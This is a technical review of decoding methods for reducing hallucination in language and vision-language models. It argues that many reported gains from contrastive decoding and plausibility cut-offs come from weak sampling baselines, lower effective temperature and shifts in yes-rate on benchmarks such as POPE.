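# Comparing decoding methods that aim to reduce hallucination: sampling baselines, contrastive decoding and plausibility cut-offs

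## How decoding methods choose tokens and how hallucination is scored

A language model hallucinates when it writes fluent text that is false or that its input does not support. For example, it may mention a fork that isn't in the photograph it is describing, or give the wrong date in answer to a history question. Some remedies retrain the model, and others use a second system to check its output. A third group needs fewer resources because it changes only the decoding, which is the rule for choosing each word from the model's predictions. Many of these methods have published gains on hallucination benchmarks, but each gain is measured against another decoding rule. If that rule picks words partly at random, a new method may score higher merely because it is less random.

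### From logits to a token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that they add up to one. The decoding method picks one token from this distribution, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In a vision-language model, an encoder first converts the picture into a series of vectors, called image tokens, and a connecting module converts these into the form the language model uses for text input.

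Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Direct sampling draws each token at random from the model's full probability distribution. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, was asked whether an image contained a cell phone. The image had no phone, and the model assigned a probability of 91.2% to "No" and 8.8% to "Yes". Greedy decoding therefore answers correctly on every run, while direct sampling answers incorrectly about once in eleven runs.

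Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so a value of 1 changes nothing, a value below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a value close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding. In the cell phone case, the odds are about 10 to 1 against "Yes". A temperature of 0.5 squares those odds, which lowers the probability of "Yes" to just under 1%, while a temperature of 2 takes their square root, which raises it to about 24%.

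Direct sampling also becomes riskier as texts get longer. The softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so thousands of absurd continuations each keep a small chance of being chosen. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) discusses this "unreliable tail" as a reason why direct sampling can drift into incoherence. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step, a 100-token caption has about a 63% chance of containing at least one token from it, and that token then becomes part of the input for every later token.

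Several methods therefore discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p, so the set is larger when the model spreads its probability more widely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling and reported that text from pure sampling was much less probable than human text, while text from maximisation was too probable and lacked variety. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. They recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

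### Contrast and the plausibility cut-off

Contrastive decoding began as a cure for repetitive and wandering text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large language model and a small one side by side, for example OPT with 13 billion parameters and OPT with 125 million. Their reasoning was that small models make the large model's mistakes more often, so a token that the large model favours much more than the small one is probably a good token. The score of a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

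score = log p(large model) − log p(small model)

Used alone, this score fails in two ways, which Li and colleagues illustrate with numbers. First, it can favor implausible tokens. In one example, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Because the score depends only on the ratio of these probabilities, "NetMessage" ranked above every sensible word. Second, the score can penalize easy tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the ratio is close to 1 and the correct token ranks below bad ones.

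So the same paper introduced the plausibility cut-off, under the name "adaptive plausibility constraint". It removes every token whose probability in the large model is too far below that of the top token, and it applies the contrast only to the rest:

keep a token if p(token) ≥ beta × p(top token)

Li and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 throughout. "NetMessage" falls far below the plausibility cut-off, and after "unic" only "orn" passes it, so the contrast cannot change the choice. Li and colleagues searched for high-scoring text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and extends the best ones, so their method involved no random draws. Most later users of the cut-off instead sample from the tokens that pass it.

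Hallucination methods generally use a single model and run it twice: an original pass on the normal input, and a contrast pass that the designers have made more prone to error. (Papers often call the two "expert" and "amateur".) Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, and Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, combine them like this:

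score = (1 + alpha) × original logit − alpha × contrast logit

This is the original logit plus alpha times the gap between the two passes. Alpha is the contrast strength, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that the formula changes a correct token's lead over a hallucinated one by alpha times the difference between their gaps. If the contrast pass lowers the correct token's logit less than the hallucinated token's, the formula shifts the scores toward the hallucination.

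The formula can also reduce randomness without improving grounding. Suppose the contrast pass yields logits that are each half as large as the originals, as a model might when its input is vague. At alpha = 1, every score is then 1.5 times the original logit, so sampling from those scores is the same as sampling from the original logits at a temperature of 0.67.

An example with invented numbers shows what the contrast and the cut-off each do. A caption begins "A man on the beach is holding a", and the photograph shows a kite. The candidates for the next token are "surfboard", "kite" and "Qty", an unrelated bit of spreadsheet text. Alpha is 1 and beta is 0.1.

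| Token | Original logit | Contrast logit | Score | Direct sampling | Contrast only | Cut-off only | Contrast and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 54.4% | 12.2% | 55.0% | 26.9% |
| kite | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 44.6% | 33.1% | 45.0% | 73.1% |
| Qty | 1.0 | −4.5 | 6.5 | 1.0% | 54.7% | 0% | 0% |

The contrast pass gets less information from the picture and favours "surfboard". Subtraction moves "kite" ahead of "surfboard", as the designers intend, but it also lifts "Qty" from 1% to first place. The cut-off is 5.4%, a tenth of the top token's 54.4%, so it removes "Qty" and leaves "kite" in first place. Without the contrast, greedy decoding would have chosen "surfboard", and sampling with only the cut-off would have chosen it more often than not. In the cell phone case, the cut-off alone determines the answer. With beta at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, which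 removes "Yes" at 8.8% and leaves only "No". Sampling therefore gives the same answer as greedy decoding for that question, whatever the contrast pass contains.

Experiments confirm that contrast depends on the cut-off when the method samples. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, tested LLaVA-1.5 on yes/no questions about objects in images, where normal sampling scored 84.9% accuracy. Visual contrastive decoding, which uses a noised image for its contrast pass, scored 87.7% with the cut-off and 83.3% without it. A variant with a misleading instruction fell from 86.9% to 82.7%. Without the cut-off, both did worse than normal sampling. Huo and colleagues' own method lost less, falling from 88.8% to 87.2%. Leng and colleagues varied both settings on the hallucination tasks of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions that also covers counts, positions and colours. The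 strength of the cut-off (beta) mattered more there than the strength of the contrast (alpha). Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the total score from 592 to 635, while changing alpha between 0.25 and 1 kept it between 578 and 592, well within the spread between runs.

Min-p sampling is this same cut-off without the contrast pass. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and say the difference is the simplicity of using the cut-off as a sampling method in its own right. The two can still give different results if they apply temperature at different points. With beta at 0.1, the cut-off keeps tokens whose logit is within 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) of the top logit. If the program applies temperature first, that distance becomes 2.3 times the temperature, so more tokens pass at higher temperatures.

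Min-p applies temperature before the cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a rainbow that should continue with "light". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" has 1.3%. At temperature 3 these become 34.4% and 8.1%, and min-p keeps both words. If the cut-off came first, with the fraction at 0.1, it would remove "sunlight" before temperature could raise its probability. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, apply the cut-off first in their version of cut-off-only sampling. The order makes no difference at temperature 1, but at any other temperature, two experiments with the same beta may filter tokens differently if they use different orders.

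### Where the contrast pass comes from

Leng and colleagues' visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds Gaussian noise to the image in many small steps and runs the model on the noisy image. The idea is that a model given little visual information relies on patterns from its training text. In their example, a picture of a black banana, "yellow" and "green" become more likely as the noise increases, and "black" becomes less likely. Subtracting the output for the noisy image from the output for the original should remove the influence of those patterns and leave what the model got from the picture.

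Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) distorts the prompt and leaves the image unchanged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a role such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction. Their formula subtracts lambda times the contrast logit from the original logit, without the usual factor of (1 + alpha) on the original logit. For lambda below 1, this equals the standard formula with alpha = lambda / (1 − lambda), sampled at a temperature of 1 + alpha. ICD as first published is therefore more random than the standard formula at the equivalent strength. Bendre and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both write ICD in the standard form when they compare it with other methods.

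Self-introspective decoding (SID), from Huo and colleagues, alters processing inside the model and leaves the image and prompt intact. After the first few layers, it ranks the image tokens by how much attention they receive from the position generating the next word, and the contrast pass continues with only the least-attended ones. The selection changes with every new word. Since the remaining layers process far fewer image tokens, SID also adds less computation than VCD or ICD, which both double it.

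AvisC, from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), does nearly the reverse. It finds "blind tokens", image tokens whose attention is more than one standard deviation above the average, and its contrast pass keeps those and sets all others to zero. It also uses a much stronger contrast, with alpha at 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model.

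The premises of SID and AvisC are hard to reconcile. Woo and colleagues found that deleting the most-attended tokens barely altered the model's answers, while deleting the others often pushed "Yes" and "No" towards an even split. Huo and colleagues found that the most-attended tokens preserved most of the model's ability, while the least-attended ones alone gave accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups measure attention in different layers, which may explain some of the disagreement. But SID subtracts the predictions the model makes from its least-attended tokens, AvisC subtracts those it makes from its most-attended ones, and both groups report fewer hallucinations, which raises the question of how much the content of the contrast pass matters.

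Context-aware decoding, from Shi and colleagues, is one of two methods that apply the idea to text. It is meant for cases where a document in the prompt should take precedence over what the model learned in training. The contrast pass runs the same model without the document. In their example, the document lists three World Cup wins for Argentina, including 2022, but the model still answers "Two". Subtracting the contrast pass weakens that outdated answer. The formula has no cut-off. For each task, Shi and colleagues used the same decoding rule with and without the contrast, so their gains cannot come from a change of sampler. They used greedy decoding for questions where the document conflicts with what the model learned, and top-p sampling at 0.9 for summaries.

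DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, needs no second input. A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, and applying the model's output stage to an earlier layer shows what it would predict from there. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) subtract the log-probabilities of an earlier layer from those of the last layer and apply the cut-off at 0.1. In their example, a question about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every depth, while "Olympia" becomes more probable only in the upper layers, so the subtraction raises its score relative to "Seattle". The normal run already produces the earlier layer's output, so the method slows greedy decoding by at most 8%. DoLa uses the plain difference from Li and colleagues' original score, so where the two layers agree completely, every token that passes the cut-off gets the same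 score.

### What the benchmarks count

POPE tests vision-language models with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions name an object that is present. The absent objects are chosen at random (the random version), from the most frequent objects (popular), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image (adversarial). The full set has 27,000 questions, with six per image in each version and 500 images from each of three collections. The scores are accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and F1, which combines precision and recall. The yes rate, the share of all questions answered "yes", shows whether a method has changed the model's general tendency to agree.

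CHAIR scores captions by comparing the objects they mention with human annotations of the image. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all object mentions that are wrong. Lower is better for both, though a short caption has fewer chances for error than a detailed one. AMBER includes both captions and yes/no questions, covers attributes and relations as well as objects, and does not need another language model as a judge.

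The text benchmarks test factual accuracy. TruthfulQA collects questions that invite common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice form compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. MC1 counts the questions where the best true answer is more probable than every false one, MC2 gives the share of the probability assigned to true answers, and MC3 counts how many of the true answers are more probable than all the false ones. FACTOR presents a passage with four possible continuations, one of them correct, and counts how often the model gives the correct one the highest probability. The model writes no text in either of these tests, so the choice between greedy decoding and sampling cannot affect the score. FActScore evaluates text the model writes. It splits a long answer, typically a biography, into small separate claims and reports the share that a reference source such as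 Wikipedia supports.

### The original claims for VCD and DoLa

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised POPE accuracy by up to 5.8 points and F1 by up to 7.4. They tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL and averaged over five runs. Their baseline, labelled "Regular" in the tables, is direct sampling. On the random questions about images from MSCOCO, a large annotated photo collection, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. Recall rose by ten points while precision fell by less than one, so the model was saying "yes" more often. A supplementary table on the random questions also includes greedy decoding. VCD's accuracy gain was only 1.4 points over greedy decoding, compared with 4.4 over direct sampling, which hints that the choice of baseline may explain much of the improvement.

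Chuang and colleagues claimed that DoLa improved the scores of LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters by 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA. They used the version of the test in which the model writes its own answers, which are scored for being both truthful and informative. The baseline was greedy decoding, so less randomness cannot account for the gain. Greedy decoding was also the baseline for their two reasoning benchmarks, StrategyQA and GSM8K; they sampled, at temperature 0.7, only for Vicuna QA, a test of chatbot answers. The TruthfulQA gain was largest at 33 billion parameters, but the share of truthful answers at that size fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score rose because the baseline had replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, to 38.1% of the questions, compared with 8.2% with DoLa.

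## How much the choice between greedy decoding and sampling moves the score

VCD gained less over greedy decoding than over direct sampling because greedy decoding already scored higher without it. Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random questions with five ways of choosing tokens. Without VCD, accuracy ranged from 79.3% (top-k sampling at temperature 1.5) to 87.1% (greedy decoding). With VCD, it ranged only from 87.0% to 88.5%, so the more random baselines, which had scored lower, gained more.

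The same happens with other models. In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested four of them with greedy decoding and with top-p sampling (p = 0.9), before applying any remedy. They used the MSCOCO part of POPE, averaging the scores over its three versions, and captions for 500 images.

| Model | POPE accuracy, greedy | POPE accuracy, top-p | CHAIR-S, greedy | CHAIR-S, top-p |
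|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 84.4% | 78.8% | 38.0% | 46.6% |
| Shikra | 81.3% | 78.9% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 76.8% | 60.6% | 35.2% | 34.8% |

Greedy decoding did better than sampling on POPE for every model. In captions, it reduced hallucination for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP but made almost no difference for the other two models. One of those was MiniGPT-4, which had the largest gap on POPE.

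Li, Shi and colleagues then added their own method, VISTA, which adjusts the model's internal activations. It raised POPE accuracy by 2.1 to 6.4 points under top-p sampling, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 under greedy decoding. For every model except LLaVA-1.5, top-p sampling with VISTA still scored below greedy decoding alone.

### Expected accuracy on a yes/no question

Simple arithmetic explains these gaps. Suppose a model assigns probability p to the correct answer to a yes/no question and 1 − p to the wrong one. Direct sampling is right with probability p, and greedy decoding is right whenever p is above one half. Over a benchmark, the expected score from sampling is therefore the average of p, while the score from greedy decoding is the share of questions on which p is above one half.

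In an invented example of ten questions, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.92 on seven, 0.70 on two and 0.08 on one.

| Questions | p | Direct sampling | Cut-off only, beta = 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.92 | 6.44 right | 7 right | 7 right |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 right | 1.40 right | 2 right |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 right | 0 right | 0 right |
| Expected accuracy | | 79.2% | 84.0% | 90.0% |

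The model's probabilities are the same in all three columns, so a better reading of the images explains none of the difference in score. The cut-off raises the score by 4.8 points because it removes the wrong answer from seven questions and the right answer from only one.

With two options, the cut-off removes the weaker one if its probability q is below beta × (1 − q), which rearranges to

q < beta / (1 + beta)

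At a beta of 0.1 this boundary is about 9.1%, and any question whose weaker answer falls below it gets the same answer on every run. At a beta of 0.5 the boundary rises to 33.3%. The two questions at 0.70 then also get the same answer on every run, and cut-off-only sampling scores 90%, the same as greedy decoding. Raising beta moves the sampler towards greedy decoding, which may partly explain why Leng and colleagues got their best MME scores at 0.5.

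The same reasoning shows when greedy decoding wins. Take a group of questions on which the model gives its preferred answer a probability of c, and let a be the share on which that answer is right. Greedy decoding scores a. Sampling scores ac + (1 − a)(1 − c), because it sometimes switches away from a right answer and sometimes away from a wrong one. The difference is

greedy − sampling = (2a − 1)(1 − c)

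With two possible answers, greedy decoding scores higher than sampling if the model's preferred answer is right more than half the time, and sampling scores higher if it is usually wrong. The less sure the model is, the more the choice matters. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on every question would score 40% by sampling and zero by greedy decoding. With more than two options, and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other options, the threshold falls from one half to the score expected from blind guessing.

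### Contrast as a lower temperature

The contrast can reduce randomness too, as the example with halved logits showed. In general, if the contrast pass produces the original logits multiplied by a constant k, the standard formula gives

score = (1 + alpha) × logit − alpha × k × logit = (1 + alpha(1 − k)) × logit

Multiplying every logit by a number is the same as dividing by its inverse, so the contrast amounts to sampling at a temperature of

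effective temperature = 1 / (1 + alpha(1 − k))

With alpha at 1 and k at 0.5, the formula gives the temperature of 0.67 in that example. If the contrast pass scores all tokens equally, k is 0 and the temperature is 0.5. A stronger contrast has more effect, so at AvisC's alpha of 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5, a k of 0.5 would give a temperature of 0.44. If the contrast pass is more confident than the original, k is above 1 and the formula makes sampling more random.

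In the ten-question example, a contrast with alpha at 1 and k at 0.5 raises expected accuracy from 79.2% to 84.1%, and adding the cut-off at 0.1 raises it to 85.6%. The total gain is 6.4 points, even though the contrast never changes which answer is most probable.

A real contrast pass produces logits equal to k times the original logits plus a remainder that differs from token to token, and only the remainder can change the order of the tokens. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) explains the factor of (1 + alpha) as a way to keep the strength of the contrast separate from the final sampling temperature. By the algebra above, the two are fully separate only when k is 1.

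Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, found both effects in text models. Their method uses the same formula, with a contrast pass that leaves out the prompt. It reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed the order of the top tokens, which a change of temperature alone cannot do.

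A fair test of contrastive decoding needs a temperature sweep, in which the same model runs without contrast at several temperatures down to greedy decoding. If one of those runs matches the contrastive method, reduced randomness is enough to explain the gain. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses a control of this kind for a method that favours more probable texts. Its baselines include sampling at temperature 1 and at a lower temperature matched to the method's strength. Greedy decoding offers a simpler check, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which token ranks first. If a contrastive method that decodes greedily beats ordinary greedy decoding, the gain must come from something other than this rescaling.

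Sampling temperature complicates the sweep because it changes the strength of the contrast. *DoubtLess* (2026), which uses contrast to shorten models' reasoning, shows that sampling at temperature T turns a contrast strength of alpha into alpha / T. An alpha of 1 reweights tokens twice as strongly at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1, so two experiments with the same alpha may apply different amounts of contrast.

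The derivation also covers only one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature at each token is not the same as favouring the texts that are most probable overall. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally likely sentences, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.3, although the sentence that starts with the second word has a probability of 0.4. For captions, then, no formula gives the temperature that matches a contrastive method, so it has to be found by experiment.

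### Greedy decoding on visual questions

*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of greedy decoding and sampling. It tests Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion on MMMU (900 questions from many academic subjects), ChartQA (1,920 questions about charts) and BLINK (1,901 questions on visual common sense). The prompts asked for the answer without any reasoning. The paper compares greedy decoding with six sampling methods, including top-k, top-p and min-p, and averages each sampling score over four random seeds. The researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the one that scored best on the test questions themselves, which favours the sampling methods.

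The last column of the table gives the best result from any sampler at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 2.

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Direct sampling | Best sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | MMMU | 45.4% | 41.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | ChartQA | 83.1% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | BLINK | 35.3% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MMMU | 52.6% | 45.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | ChartQA | 82.1% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
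| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | BLINK | 41.6% | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MMMU | 34.8% | 32.9% | 35.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | ChartQA | 23.5% | 19.7% | 22.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | BLINK | 39.9% | 38.8% | 39.8% |

Greedy decoding beat direct sampling in every comparison, by 1.2 to 7.0 points. Top-p was the only sampler to beat greedy decoding, with LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU. Its lead was 0.9 points, or about eight questions, which is within the typical variation between seeds. The size of greedy decoding's advantage depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, which the main comparison omits, sampling runs with the 3B model scored between 43.6% and 45.4% on MMMU, and several matched greedy decoding.

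Most of the mistakes that sampling added were real errors. Chen, Liu and colleagues examined 177 ChartQA questions that greedy decoding answered correctly and top-k sampling did not. Only 2.5% of these failures were near misses that meant the same as the right answer. Many were numbers off by more than 20%, and some were the wrong type of answer, such as "Yes" instead of 79.

The results for min-p, which is sampling with only a cut-off, fit the arithmetic less well. With the 3B model at temperature 1, min-p scored about the same as unfiltered sampling on ChartQA, 0.9 points lower on MMMU and 2.6 points higher on BLINK. With the 7B model on ChartQA, it scored about 71.5% at all three temperatures, far below the 78.0% for unfiltered sampling. Removing improbable tokens should move accuracy towards that of greedy decoding, at least for one-word answers, so something else in the set-up may have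 differed.

There is less evidence on hallucination itself. MM-HallBench has 96 questions, and GPT-4o grades the answers. With the 3B model, 34% of answers contained hallucinations under both greedy decoding and beam search, compared with 35% to 43% under the samplers. One percentage point is about one answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues also cite POPE results in support, but those figures come from Li, Shi and colleagues, so they are not a second confirmation.

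Chen, Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The accuracy of greedy answers cannot be lower than their average confidence minus their average calibration error. The accuracy of sampled answers cannot be higher than their average confidence plus their own error. Greedy decoding therefore does at least as well whenever

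confidence of greedy answers − confidence of sampled answers ≥ the sum of the two calibration errors

For instance, if greedy answers average 88% confidence with an error of 3 points, at least 85% are right. If sampled answers average 80% confidence with an error of 4 points, at most 84% are right. With the 3B model and top-p sampling on ChartQA, the left side exceeded the right by 0.17. The model's first choice there had an average confidence of 87.6% and was right 86.2% of the time, while its second choice, which a sampler can pick, was right only 7.4% of the time.

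The condition can also guide the choice of method in advance. It held for top-k sampling on 200 ChartQA training questions, and greedy decoding then scored higher on the validation set. But the proof concerns the most probable complete answer, which greedy decoding is guaranteed to find only when the answer is a single token. ChartQA answers are often longer, and the 3B model scored 83.1% there with greedy decoding but at most 81.4% with beam search, which looks for more probable texts, so calibration may not fully explain greedy decoding's lead on ChartQA.

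A model whose first choices are poorly calibrated may not meet the condition. If it doesn't, greedy decoding is not guaranteed to beat sampling, though it still may. LLaVA-1.5's first choices were worse calibrated than those of the Qwen models. Its score of 34.8% on MMMU was also not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so by the earlier arithmetic greedy decoding could gain little over sampling.

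### Where sampling remains the right baseline

Greedy decoding is a poor baseline for long, open-ended text because it tends to repeat itself. Li, Holtzman and colleagues measured diversity on a scale where text without repeated phrases scores 1. Greedy continuations scored 0.08 for news, 0.03 for Wikipedia text and 0.02 for stories. Greedy decoding seems to be less of a problem for detailed captions. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried seven decoding methods with Qwen2.5-VL 7B on CapArena, which uses GPT-4o to compare a model's captions of 600 images with those of other models, and greedy decoding scored best.

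Models that write out long reasoning before answering can also get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested such models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had produced its training examples, looped in 4%. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops, although the small model's answers stayed longer than QwQ-32B's. One compromise is to sample the reasoning and decode only the final answer greedily. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B reached 48.3% accuracy on BLINK with this method, compared with 46.1% with ordinary sampling and 45.7% with greedy decoding throughout.

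Even for factual questions, the best temperature can depend on which error the benchmark counts. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents at four temperatures, running each configuration eight times. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But when questions were about people, things or details that the documents didn't mention, most models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures. Endless repetition was up to 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

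Greedy decoding isn't available or advisable for some commercial models. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, used temperature 0 for most models but kept the default for OpenAI's GPT models, which don't let users set the temperature. It also kept Gemini at 1.0, because Google warns that lower values can make Gemini 3 loop. Where *HalluHard* varied the temperature, the effect on hallucination was negligible.

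Sampling is also necessary when a system draws several answers to the same question, since greedy decoding would return the same one each time. In the ten-question example, greedy decoding always fails the question where p is 0.08, but ten samples have a 57% chance of including the right answer. This helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as unit tests for code. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, drew about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures, for four models on code, mathematics and social reasoning. At higher temperatures, the models solved some questions that they never solved at temperature 0, and the best temperature depended on the number of samples allowed.

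Some hallucination detectors also need varied answers, because they check whether repeated samples agree in meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested such detectors at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally produced more disagreement but did not consistently improve detection, and the best temperature differed between datasets.

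## Visual contrastive decoding on yes/no questions

Greedy decoding and sampling can score differently on the same questions, so a test of contrastive decoding has to treat them separately. Yin and colleagues did this in the paper with the cell phone example, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They ran VCD, SID and ICD on LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Qwen-VL-Chat (7 billion), using questions from POPE, which takes its images from MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA.

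Yin and colleagues trace the published gains to two causes. Contrast makes the models answer "yes" more often, which raises accuracy on question sets where they said it too rarely. The plausibility cut-off makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. They conclude that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination. Their tables support most of this conclusion, but don't establish that the gains are entirely unrelated.

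### Greedy decoding: more objects found, more objects invented

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding on two of POPE's nine question sets (three versions for each of three collections). The ICD row appears only in Yin and colleagues' April 2025 preprint, not in the final paper.

| Decoding | MSCOCO random: accuracy | Yes rate | False-yes rate | GQA adversarial: accuracy | Yes rate | False-yes rate |
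|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% |
| Greedy with SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 4.4% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 27.9% |
| Greedy with ICD | 86.3% | 38.2% | 1.9% | 80.9% | 52.0% | 21.1% |

POPE is balanced, so a perfect model would answer "yes" to 50% of the questions. Without VCD, the model's yes rate on MSCOCO random was well below that, and VCD's extra "yes" answers raised accuracy by 1.5 points. On GQA adversarial, the model already answered "yes" too often, and VCD lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

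The false-yes rate is the share of absent objects that the model accepts, which is what POPE was designed to detect. Yin and colleagues don't report it, but on a balanced benchmark it follows from the two figures they do report:

recall = accuracy + yes rate − 50%

false-yes rate = yes rate − accuracy + 50%

On MSCOCO random, VCD raised recall from 76.3% to 85.0% and the false-yes rate from 2.1% to 7.8%. Each set has 1,500 questions about objects in the image and 1,500 about absent objects, so the model recognised about 130 more objects that were present and accepted about 85 more that were not. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it rose even though the number of hallucinated objects nearly quadrupled.

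The same calculation works for all the paper's greedy results, which cover nine question sets for each LLaVA model and the three MSCOCO sets for Qwen-VL. VCD and SID raised the false-yes rate in all 21 comparisons. With both LLaVA models, VCD improved accuracy on MSCOCO random and MSCOCO popular but reduced it on the other seven sets. Averaged over all nine, it lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 83.3% for the 7B model and from 85.7% to 85.3% for the 13B model. Qwen-VL answered "yes" to only 38% to 40% of the MSCOCO questions, and VCD raised its accuracy on all three sets, by 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5 points.

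Yin and colleagues' claim that accuracy rises as the yes rate approaches 50% roughly holds on MSCOCO but fails elsewhere. On GQA random, VCD moved the 13B model's yes rate from 45.1% to 49.7%, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.1%. Extra "yes" answers improve accuracy only if recall rises by more than the false-yes rate does. Here recall rose by 3.2 points and the false-yes rate by 6.0.

VCD and SID push models towards "yes", but ICD lowered the yes rate on both sets in the table, so the effect does not hold for contrastive decoding in general. Bendre and colleagues independently found that the three methods shifted the yes rate in the same directions, using LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding on all 9,000 MSCOCO questions. VCD raised the yes rate from 41.2% to 48.2% and SID from 41.3% to 44.3%, while ICD lowered it from 41.3% to 40.0%. None of the three changed accuracy by more than half a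 point, and only SID improved it.

### Why a noisy image pushes the answer towards "yes"

For a yes/no question, the contrast formula acts on a single number, the lead of "yes" over "no" in logits. At a contrast strength of 1,

new lead = 2 × original lead − lead in the contrast pass

Suppose "yes" has a lead of −1 over "no", so the model favours "no", and the noised image changes this lead to −3. The new lead is 2 × (−1) + 3 = +1, and the answer flips to "yes". In general, a "no" becomes a "yes" whenever the noised image more than doubles the lead of "no".

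The contrast pass does lean towards "no". When Yin and colleagues scored the answers to the noised images alone, the yes rate on MSCOCO random fell from 39.2% to 28.2% and accuracy fell to 76.7%. By the formulas above, recall dropped to 54.9% and the false-yes rate dropped from 2.1% to 1.5%. On GQA adversarial, the false-yes rate dropped from 23.1% to 19.8%. The noise mostly made the model miss things rather than hallucinate more, and subtracting a pass that leans towards "no" pushes answers towards "yes".

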